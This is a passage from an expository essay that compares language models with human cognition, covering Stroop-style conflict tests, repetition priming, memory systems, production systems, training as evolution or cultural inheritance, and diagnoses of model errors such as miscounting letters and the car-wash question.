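Researchers can also look for conflict inside the network. *Signatures of human-like processing* (2025) examined how a model's preference changes from layer to layer before it answers. On questions where people would be expected to feel torn, the models at first favoured the competing wrong answer. These changes helped predict measures of human processing, and did so better than the model's final probabilities alone. Larger models did not always show the more human-like pattern.

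People also tend to do better on an incongruent trial when it follows another incongruent trial, perhaps because the first heightens their control over attention. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in 12 of 13 models that take in both images and text. The exception was the most accurate model, which may have had little room to improve. The models' result may have a simpler explanation, however. After a model names the blue ink of the word "red", its context contains an example of naming ink and ignoring the word. A congruent trial provides no such example, because reading the word and naming its colour give the same answer.

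### Losing hold of the rule in a long list

A person can keep naming ink colours through a long list of words. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested whether models can too, using images of up to 40 coloured words. *AI fails classic attention test*, PNAS Nexus' summary of their 2026 paper, reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five incongruent words (colour names printed in a different colour), 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for the longest lists, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude.

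The models named the colours of strings such as "XXXX" almost perfectly, and the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports excellent accuracy when word and colour matched. Their errors on the incongruent lists came from reading the words, not simply from failing to see the colours or losing their place. This looks very much like an automatic response taking over from a rule.

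Patel argues that transformers lack a mechanism for giving a goal priority from the start and maintaining that priority. He argues that attention can reduce the practised response's influence but cannot block it. He also says that models could probably learn to handle longer lists with more training, but he expects this skill to be specific to the task.

Some models wrote and ran code to identify the colours, and when they did, they tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel does not count this as passing because it avoids the test, just as a person would by blurring their vision so as not to read the words. That rule is sensible for a test of inhibition, but someone who wants to know whether a model will stick to an instruction might reasonably count a reliable workaround as a success.

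The journal's summary reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. If the failure shrinks as models improve, it is less likely to be built into transformers. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this by testing 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Its Stroop task used a written colour label instead of coloured ink.

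The models were right on 92.6% of congruent trials but only 55.5% of incongruent ones, while people who had done the original task were right on 97.6% and 92.5%. On incongruent trials, the models gave the word they were supposed to ignore 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Conflict raised the models' error rate by 32 percentage points more than it raised people's. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, this difference was only about four points and could have been due to chance.

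The larger models use the same basic kind of attention as the smaller ones, so this result is evidence against a fixed limit that stops any transformer from following a rule over a habit. Hou and colleagues did not ask for 40 colours at once, so the result doesn't show what happens with long lists. Their version also replaced the contest between reading and seeing with a choice between two written words. In another of their tasks, models had to respond to one colour and hold back for others. None of the nine larger models responded when it should have held back, whereas people did 21.4% of the time. But people had to answer quickly, and the models had no time limit.

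### What happens when a word comes up again

Conflict tasks measure control by creating situations where a practised response hurts performance. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) instead used repetition priming, in which seeing a word affects how someone responds to it later. They reasoned that automatic priming should survive intervening words, while controlled processing should be more sensitive to context.

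They tested seven base models and eight instruction-trained ones, with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The models had to classify words such as "tiger" and "hammer" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 words appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. Ren and Wang measured how strongly a model favoured the right answer:

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

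priming = margin at a later appearance − margin at the first appearance

For example, if a model first gives "living" a probability of 0.9 and "nonliving" 0.1, the margin is log(9), or about 2.2 in natural logarithms. If the probabilities later become 0.99 and 0.01, the margin rises to about 4.6, so the priming effect is about 2.4. A negative effect would mean that seeing the word before had reduced the margin in favor of the right answer.

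Forty people did the same task with ten of the words. In a further test, shown in the last row of the table, the researchers kept the repeated words but replaced the model's earlier answers with dots.

| | Base models | Instruction-trained models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from first to fourth appearance | Margin rose by 5.0 to 6.9 in all seven models | Margin mostly rose by less, and fell in two of the eight models | Response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1% |
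| Effect of more words in between | None found | Less benefit in five of the eight models, after statistical correction | Less benefit in response time |
| Average priming without the earlier answers | +0.70 | −2.36 | Not tested |

Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, that instruction-trained models re-evaluate them in a controlled way, and that people fall in between. People benefited less from an earlier encounter when more words came in between, as instruction-trained models did, but they never did worse because of it, which was also true of base models. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between base and instruction-trained models widened with size, and at 14 billion weights an earlier encounter began to make the instruction-trained model do worse.

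A second experiment gave similar results with sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___", where the target word was "rash". By the fourth appearance, the target word's log-probability had risen by 2.1 to 4.1 in the base models and by 0.6 to 1.9 in the instruction-trained ones. A separate group of 38 people produced the target 11.2% of the time with no earlier encounter, 28.4% after one and 41.7% after three.

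The researchers also looked for the cause of priming in two pairs of models by switching off the ten attention heads whose attention to a word's earlier appearances best predicted it. In the base version of Llama 3, priming dropped from 6.89 to 2.62, whereas switching off ten random heads left it at 6.12. In the instruction-trained version, it hardly changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. The Qwen results were similar. This is good evidence that the base models find a word's earlier appearance and use it.

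It is less clear that the models are reactivating the word itself. When "tiger" comes up a second time, the context already contains "tiger" followed by "living", so a base model can do well by copying the earlier answer. Without the earlier answers, the effect shrank by about 85%, which suggests that copying accounts for most of it. In a related test, the researchers replaced "living" and "nonliving" with the letters A and B and then swapped the letters. Three of the seven base models still benefited significantly from having seen a word before, but none of the instruction-trained models did. So there is some priming for the word itself, but much less than the main figures suggest.

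These results also complicate the mapping from weights to habits and from context to control, because the base models' "automatic" response depends on earlier text in the context. This could still fit Sripada's view if copying is itself a habit. The habit would then be stored in the weights, but the repeated word would come from the context. Pretraining text is full of repetition, so models get a lot of practice at repeating what came before, and the crayon experiment relies on the same tendency.

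"Controlled" may also overstate what the instruction-trained models do. Ren and Wang point out that post-training may simply have taught them to avoid repetition. Becoming less confident that a tiger is alive after a row of dots is not a sign of better control. The base models were unaffected by what came in between, but that is not much like human habit either, since even people's fast and accurate responses benefited less after a longer gap.

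### Fast and slow learning systems

Habits and goals both depend on memory, and the contrast between weights and context resembles one drawn by an influential theory of why people have more than one kind of memory. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores particular events, while the cortex changes slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common.

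The theory starts from a weakness of neural networks called catastrophic interference. Suppose a network has learned about many birds, and we then train it only on penguins until it learns that they swim and cannot fly. The weight changes can damage what it learned earlier about robins. Mixing penguins with other animals during training avoids this problem but takes longer. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly suggested that the hippocampus avoids it by storing a new experience and replaying it to the cortex over time, mixed with other experiences.

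Language models fit this theory fairly closely in some respects. Training changes the weights slowly over a great variety of text, which is how the theory says the cortex should learn. A model can also use a new fact in its context after a single mention, which is more like the hippocampus. The main difference is that nothing passes from the context to the weights while people use the model. A model that reads a name in one conversation will not have it in the next unless some other system puts it back into the context or a developer trains the model on it.

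*Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024) applies the idea of two learning systems to the order of practice. People often learn material that follows a simple rule better in blocks, one topic at a time, but do better with mixed practice when there is no such rule. Neural networks in the study showed both patterns. Blocks helped in-context learning but hurt in-weights learning, because new material overwrote old. A single network can therefore behave like two learning systems. The paper compares in-context learning with working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use, rather than with the hippocampus. A context is both a record of particular events and the material a model is working on, so each comparison captures only part of what it does.

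*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) proposes a more specific match, between in-context learning and memory for events. When people recall a list of words, one word tends to bring its neighbours to mind, the next word more often than the previous one. Transformers contain attention heads called induction heads that work in a related way. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later the word "Marie" again. An attention head in an early layer adds information to the model's representation of "Curie" that "Marie" came before it. When the second "Marie" appears, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to locate "Curie" and raises the probability that the model predicts it next.

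This gives a concrete reason to expect one word to cue the next. Sripada notes that models also favour the first and last items of a list over those in the middle, as people do. But similar patterns of recall can have different causes. People have to recall the list from memory, while a model can still read it.

### Working memory or an open page?

Hou and colleagues' results show how much this difference matters. In most of the memory tasks, the material stayed in the models' context throughout, whereas people in the original studies had to remember it.

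| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of nine digits repeated correctly | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Lists of three digits repeated correctly in reverse | 96.1% | 61.1% |
| Words recalled from a list of 16 on the first attempt | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Wrongly reporting a match with the letter two places back | 7.1% | 32.8% |

Someone who can repeat nine digits would have no trouble reversing three, but the smaller models often failed to do this. The models' results make more sense if we think of the context as a page that stays open than as a larger version of human working memory. Copying a long row of digits from a page is easy, but reversing even three requires an operation on them.

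In a word-list memory test, people heard the same list several times and recalled about one and a half more words with each round. The models did best at the start and then got slightly worse. They also produced far more words that weren't on the list than people did. On a different set of lists, designed to make people falsely remember a related word, the models accepted 45.1% of the related words, compared with 76.5% for people who had not been warned.

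In the last task in the table, called the n-back, a person sees one letter at a time and has to say whether it matches the letter n places back. In the 2-back version, the correct answer at the third letter of G, V, G is "match". Like people, the models were more likely to give a false match for a lure, which is a letter that had appeared recently but in the wrong position. But the models also reported matches for many ordinary letters, so the lure effect alone is not good evidence that models and people do the task in the same way. This problem was no smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion weights. Only the three reasoning models that Hou and colleagues tested were better than people at telling true matches from lures.

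Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suggest that attention limits how well models do the n-back task, since their performance falls as n grows. They trained simple transformers on the task and found that attention became more spread out as n increased. Hou and colleagues cite work showing that a model may also fail because it misunderstood the instructions, in which case its score is weak evidence about its memory.

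People with good working memory tend to have good control of attention. De Langis and colleagues (2026) found that this connection does not hold for the ten language models they tested. The models mostly scored above published human norms for working memory but were not correspondingly better at tasks that require control. We would expect this if a model's context works like an open page. People need control to keep information in mind while something else competes for their attention, so their memory scores partly reflect that control, whereas a model can score well just by reading the text in front of it.

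A model can still have trouble using the right information from its context when several items compete. Psychologists call it proactive interference when an old password comes to mind instead of the new one, and retroactive interference when learning the new password makes you forget the old one. In a 2026 study of 39 language models, early items tended to block later ones, whereas in people new learning more often disrupts the old. This suggests that the context has memory-like biases, though not the usual human ones, since an open page should not favour early or late items.

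### Making tea with a production system

Sripada also compares transformers with production systems, which cognitive scientists have used for decades to model how the mind is organised. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) defines a production as a condition paired with an action. When the symbols in a shared workspace meet the condition, the action may add information to the workspace or delete it. In such theories, the workspace corresponds roughly to working memory, and long-term memory holds a great many productions.

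Sripada's example is a robot that makes tea. A programmer could give it a fixed sequence of steps: walk to the kitchen, pick up the kettle, fill it, boil the water and pour. A production system would instead have rules such as these:

- If the kettle is empty, fill it.
- If the water is cold, boil it.
- If the water is hot, pour it on the tea.

Suppose somebody drops ice cubes into the hot kettle. The robot with the fixed sequence pours cold water on the tea, but the one with the rules checks the kettle, finds that the water is cold and boils it again, even though the programmer didn't anticipate this.

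In a transformer, the counterpart of the workspace is the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. A layer does not rewrite the whole list but makes a change to it:

new state = old state + sum of (degree of match × addition)

An attention head measures how well a "query" from the current token matches a "key" from each earlier one. The better the match, the more it adds of that earlier token's "value", a third set of numbers. The other main part of each layer similarly checks the state for certain patterns and adds something when it finds them. Both in effect apply rules of the form "to the extent that this pattern is present, add that". Unlike the tea robot's rules, which either apply or don't, these can apply by degrees, so training can adjust them gradually.

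*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* shows that a transformer can run a production system. It presents a simple language for writing production systems and a method for translating programs in that language into the weights of a transformer. This does not show that ordinary training produces anything like the rules a cognitive scientist would write.

The resemblance in overall organisation is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Engineers built the residual stream into the network because very deep networks were hard to train without something like it, so models did not learn this part in training. As Sripada mentions, the logician Emil Post showed that production systems can express any computation a computer can carry out. A mind and a machine could therefore both be production systems without sharing any particular rule.

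The comparison is more informative when it predicts where people will have trouble. Richard Lewis, Sripada's collaborator at Michigan, had earlier helped build a production system that predicts how long people take to read sentences. In the ungrammatical sentence "The problem in the classrooms were solved", readers slow down at "were" because it is plural and "classrooms" looks like a possible subject. Sripada reports that a transformer's attention at "were" spreads over both "problem" and "classrooms", whereas with "was" it settles on "problem". According to Sutton, in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, such attention patterns predict how long people's eyes stay on particular words, although the models weren't trained to do this. This similarity in how people and models retrieve earlier words would be worth knowing even if neither were a production system.

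## Is training more like evolution or cultural inheritance than one person's learning?

Perceptual learning, implicit learning, fast and slow thinking, and habit all describe how one person learns or thinks. Some researchers think one person is the wrong comparison for a language model, which starts with random weights and then processes more text than anyone could read. They instead compare its training with the evolution of a species, or with the way a culture passes on what its members have worked out.

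### How much more does a model read?

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites an estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, and reports that Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures make it five:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

An English token is typically about three-quarters of a word, so the ratio in words is somewhat lower, though still above 100,000.

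The linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro (2026) write in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* that a person would need 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Their figure came from ChatGPT, but it is right for 300 billion words at 200 words a minute. The table applies the same speed to the other amounts and counts each token as a word. The figure for a five-year-old comes from Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

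| Learner | Amount of language | Time to read it without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Child at five | about 50 million words | 6 months |
| Child at 13 | about 100 million words | 11 months |
| GPT-3 | about 300 billion tokens | 2,855 years |
| Llama 3 | about 15 trillion tokens | about 143,000 years |

These numbers leave out everything a child sees, touches and does. Even so, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that thousands of years of exposure fit the timescale of evolution, not childhood.

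### Training as evolution

Children know things about grammar that nobody taught them. English speakers shorten "that is good" to "that's good", but they don't shorten "I know what that is" to "I know what that's". Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro discuss a similar restriction in Dutch. Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is too limited to explain such knowledge, so they must be born with some constraints on what a human grammar can be. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus and call the inborn constraints Universal Grammar.

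Steven Piantadosi and others think language models refute this argument. If a network without an inborn grammar can master English, perhaps a child can too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that this confuses three processes. In learning, an individual gradually picks things up from experience. In maturation, which is Chomsky's view of language, an inborn ability unfolds once a child hears some speech, much as an organ grows once the body has food. In evolution, blind variation and selection shape a population over generations. They think training a model is a kind of evolution, so we can't infer from its success whether children learn their language or mature into it. They add that a transformer's design already favours some patterns over others, so a model isn't a blank slate.

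Their argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished four kinds of creature by how they become competent. Darwinian creatures, such as a spider spinning a web, have fixed behaviour shaped by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures learn from rewards and punishments during their own lives. Popperian creatures can try out an action in their heads before risking it. Gregorian creatures, above all people, think with tools that others have made, most importantly language.

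Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro see a language model as a Darwinian creature that evolves in an environment of text written by Gregorian creatures. In their analogy, the population is the set of all possible weight settings, each training step is a small mutation, and prediction error determines what survives.

This mapping fits pretraining badly. Developers usually train one network at a time, and it neither competes with others nor reproduces. Nearly all the other possible weight settings never exist, so they don't form a population as a million spiders do. The training program also calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, whereas variation in spiders' genes is blind. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define learning as a gradual process that depends entirely on exposure, which fits pretraining better than their definition of evolution does.

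Unlike evolution, pretraining also supplies specific facts. A base model can name the capital of Peru before anyone uses it, whereas people have to learn this after birth.

On the evolutionary view, a model should cope with new problems only as far as they resemble its training text. But separate lineages can evolve the same solution, as sharks and dolphins evolved similar body shapes, and van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro suggest that training may have arrived at principles like those of human grammar. If so, a model should correctly judge constructions that almost never appear in any text. It should also learn an unfamiliar human language from little data and have trouble with an invented language that breaks the principles. These predictions are worth testing, though a model that learned its grammar in some other way might pass the same tests.

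### What models learn from a child's share of text

Researchers can test Piantadosi's argument more directly by giving a model no more language than a child gets. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, they try to train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words.

The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. GPT-BERT was also trained to fill in gaps using the words on both sides. GPT-2, which only predicts the next token, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

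*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on the grammar benchmark BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Learning much of basic grammar therefore doesn't require trillions of words. These models were still worse than people at broader tests of language understanding.

The results are weaker for the constructions at the centre of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. GPT-2 scored 65% on a test of these after training on 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and more text of the same kind, up to 50 million words, did not help. Children have roughly adult syntax by age five, after hearing about that many words.

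The models even had some advantages over children. Most went through their training text several times. The current rules allow ten passes, so a model limited to 100 million words of text can process a billion words in all.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, but that the models' failures don't prove Universal Grammar either, since a different kind of network might succeed. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first challenge, say it showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a psychologically plausible way.

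The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, as of 6 May, the best grammar score in any of these languages on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75%, on the English BLiMP under the 100-million-word limit. It also presents a model trained only on French that scored 85.97% on a similar test in Quebec French, though scores on tests in different languages are not strictly comparable.

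GPT-2 did equally well on BLiMP whether it trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia, although another study found an advantage for child-oriented text. Bazin and colleagues suspect that children and models learn differently, because a good model of a child should benefit from the kind of language children hear. But they also note that children in some societies hear little speech addressed to them.

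In-context learning did not reliably appear at this scale. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from its context, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. An eight-month-old, by contrast, can pick out invented words after two minutes of listening. This supports a looser comparison with evolution, in which pretraining has to build an ability to learn quickly that infants already have, though it does so without mutation or selection.

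### Inheriting other people's concepts

Text also contains the results of other people's thinking. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that many people have built up over generations. Very few people could invent number words, but children learn them easily. People who have no number words struggle with exact quantities, even when they live among others who count. To predict text well, a network has to learn more than which words follow which, and Lupyan and colleagues think it recovers a compressed model of the world as people see it.

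They think people depend on this inheritance too. They cite evidence that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with theory of mind, and that people learn categories more easily when the categories have names. On this account, neither people nor models have to invent most of the concepts they use.

A learner with ready-made concepts can combine them in ways that nobody has written down. We would therefore expect models to solve some new problems, but to have more trouble with those that call for a new concept. Lupyan and colleagues separately predict that networks trained without language will manage the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but struggle with theory of mind, analogy and skills unrelated to survival. Testing this would require systematically comparing networks trained with and without language.

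Brain imaging gives some reason for doubt, because the areas that respond to sentences are not active when people work with numbers or think about what others believe. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is for communication, not thought. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language can help an ability develop even if the brain later uses separate areas for it.

Tenenbaum (2026) objects in *Language Is Not All You Need* that children acquire language with minds that can already model the world. Even mice, which have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, can work out how to move and handle objects. A language model has only its training data to build on, so Tenenbaum expects it to generalise weakly and unpredictably to situations outside that data. Lupyan's account explains how text could supply many human concepts, but it doesn't show that text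 can replace everything a child starts with.

### A library, a market or a mind?

Lupyan and colleagues still compare a model with a thinker. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use what others have found out. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, calls the position "Gopnikism", after the psychologist Alison Gopnik, and describes language models as a new form of information retrieval.

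Language models are compared with markets because both compress information. A price sums up a great deal about who makes a product and who wants it, and a buyer can use the price without knowing any of this. A model similarly reduces a huge body of text to something people can use, but loses detail.

Training optimizes average accuracy, so Farrell and colleagues expect models to do best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in rare or new ones. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, add that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar. But Farrell and colleagues think models might also find connections between areas of knowledge that no individual has noticed.

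Comparing a model to a cultural technology such as a library explains where its knowledge comes from better than what it can do with that knowledge. A model can be a cultural technology in its social role and still reason in ways that a library does not. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, which a library catalogue can't do. These systems relied on centuries of other people's mathematics, as human mathematicians also do.

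### Copying the mind instead of studying the world

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), the AI researcher Sergey Levine suggests that models resemble minds because people learned about the world and wrote down what they thought, and models copy the mind's functions from this record. He calls training an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Another possible explanation is that the brain and the models learn in similar ways. On this view, if a simple algorithm produces abilities like ours, the brain probably uses a similar one.

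This would explain why models that learn to predict video have achieved less, even though video contains a lot of information about the physical world. A video model has to infer much of what writers have already put into words. If Levine is right, a model's human-like answers are weak evidence that it learned as people do.

Whether a model that learns by copying can solve new problems depends on what it has copied. A pupil who copies the teacher's method for long division can divide numbers that nobody has divided before, which a pupil who only memorises answers can't do. Levine writes about copying the mind's function, which is closer to copying the method. That would let a model solve problems that aren't in its training text, though perhaps only by using ways of thinking that are.

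Some of what models learn in pretraining doesn't obviously copy anything people do. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length with curves that represent character counts, while a person can see the edge of the page. Llama's mechanism for counting down also helps it end DNA sequences, which don't record human thought.

Reinforcement learning on tasks takes models further from copying. For example, a model writes several solutions to a programming problem, a computer runs them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that worked. A solution that works may be one that no person has written. Copying still matters, because the model's early attempts depend on what it learned in pretraining, and training can't reinforce a solution the model never produces.

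In Dennett's terms, this is Skinnerian learning. It also involves more variation and selection than pretraining, so it might have suited van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's comparison better. They discuss only reinforcement learning from human ratings, which they liken to sexual selection. When a computer checks the results instead, a model can discover methods that human raters would not have thought of, as long as the computer can recognise a correct result.

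## What do the analogies say about why models make mistakes?

Knowing why a person made a mistake helps us choose a remedy. Someone who misreads a sign may need glasses, while someone who drives to the office on a Saturday out of habit only needs a reminder. Comparisons with human cognition suggest causes for a model's mistakes, so two comparisons can lead to different remedies for the same mistake.

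### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Many language models used to say that "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. On Mindscape, Sripada explained this as a limit of perception, since a model's "sensory primitives" are tokens and it rarely deals with individual letters. Anyone who knew how models take in text would have expected the mistake, so Sripada doesn't count it as evidence that models think differently from people. In Hesse's terms, the perception of letters belongs to the negative analogy.

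In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always said 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Spelling the word out turns each letter into a token the model can read, and it also gives the model intermediate steps in which to keep count. R1's success therefore fits either explanation of V3's errors, a limit of perception or a lack of slow thinking.

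A third possibility is that the model answers "two" out of habit. People who ask how to spell "strawberry" often want to know whether "berry" has one r or two, so "two" may be a common answer in the training text.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: tokens hide the letters | Show the model separate letters | Put spaces between the letters but allow no written steps. Accuracy should rise. |
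| Fast thinking: the model answers before it has counted | Let it write out steps | Use spaced letters throughout, and compare answers with and without written steps. The steps should still help. |
| Habit: a common answer wins | Tell the model to ignore the usual answer, or train it on unusual cases | Add a fourth r to "strawberry". The model should keep giving its old answer. |

Habit can't explain every error of this kind. When they answered without reasoning, the models that Halimeh and colleagues tested also miscounted the letters in invented words, which have no usual answer. The DeepSeek example also suggests that tokens are only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues say that a model might receive DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The only D would then be its own token, and the model would miscount because it didn't use what it had learned about the spelling of the other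 three tokens.

### Easy questions about pictures

The evidence for a limit of perception is better when models look at pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four versions in a family correctly four times each was only 85.8%.

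Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. This percentage partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them came with an image and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. An AI model also assigned the causes of the errors, although a second model produced almost the same figure.

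The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing the same model on the same questions. When the researchers turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning down from high to low, its reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. If the model misread pictures because it reasoned too little, extra reasoning should have helped more. GPT-5.5 solved only 10.6% of the visual puzzles in the earlier *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) at its highest effort setting, while three people averaged 96.1%.

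Asking a question several times can also help tell a fixed limit from an occasional lapse. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and giving it four tries raised this only to 97.9% because it nearly always failed the same questions. When a leading model failed one version of a question, it could usually solve the other three in the same family, so it didn't lack the general skill. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, which suggests that something about that version was hard for models to make out. Across all the models, though, about half of the unreliability came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

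People mostly make different mistakes. Among the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered for the exam, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

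When a model recommends walking to a nearby car wash, *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, attributes the mistake to a learned default. Walking is usually sensible when a place is nearby, and the model doesn't override this answer when it should. The comparison with habit would suggest the same diagnosis, though many test designers would call the mistake a failure of common sense. The obvious alternative explanation is that the model doesn't know that the car has to be at the car wash.

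Asking about the relevant fact on its own can help show whether a model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that are impossible for a simple reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. The best model avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. Sometimes a model noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. When the researchers took these cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task, the models answered over 90% correctly. The models clearly had the knowledge in these cases, but they had already noticed the problem the first time, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where a model never mentioned it.

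The habit diagnosis also predicts that a weaker cue will cause fewer errors. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Distance should make no difference, since the car has to be there in every case. Yet the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did when the models considered a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount:

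preference for walking ≈ preference at that distance for an ordinary trip − effect of needing the car

Six of the models recommended walking at 100 metres and did not switch to driving until somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always recommended driving, but only because it showed little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so its correct answer was not evidence that it had reasoned about the car.

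A model can also get the question right because it always gives the cautious answer. Li and colleagues suggest asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has understood the first question should now say "walk". They built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle and scored each model as follows:

selectivity = P(cautious answer when needed) − P(cautious answer when not needed)

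Claude Opus 4.6 gave the cautious answer every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. People scored 0.87 and Llama 4 Scout 0.41. All ten models wrongly gave the cautious answer more often than they wrongly left it out, except on questions like the original one, in which an object has to be present. On those questions, the models still often missed the condition.

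If a model makes a mistake because a habit overrides its goal, bringing the goal to mind should help. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 20 trials, but got it right in 85% when it first had to state the situation and the task. Telling it about the user's car and where it was parked raised its score only to 30%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same method worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was the only instruction, but in 0% to 30% of trials inside a long commercial prompt. This resembles Sripada's finding that a very long rule is somewhat less effective at overriding a habitual answer.

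Neither study included anything like the gift card question, so the instructions may simply have made the models favour driving. Wu and colleagues also improved their models' scores by telling them to check whether a task was feasible, but all their tasks were impossible, so they couldn't test whether the models had also become more likely to reject feasible ones. When Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, using both questions in each pair, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. One of the three instructions, to think step by step, had almost no effect. This counts against hasty thinking as the main cause of the mistakes, although some of the models may already have been reasoning by default.

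People make this mistake too. The software company Opper asked 10,000 people the question for its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and 71.5% correctly said to drive, better than 48 of the 53 models. Sripada was about to say "walk" on first hearing the question.

Two models that make the same mistake may need different fixes. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used probes on two models' internal activity to detect whether a hidden condition applied, and the probes were right at least 88% of the time. They then took the activity produced by a prompt that stated the condition and copied it into the model as it processed the original question. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The probe results are weaker evidence that the models "know" the condition, because the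 probes might have picked up on differences in wording between the prompts.

### When the right answer is improbable

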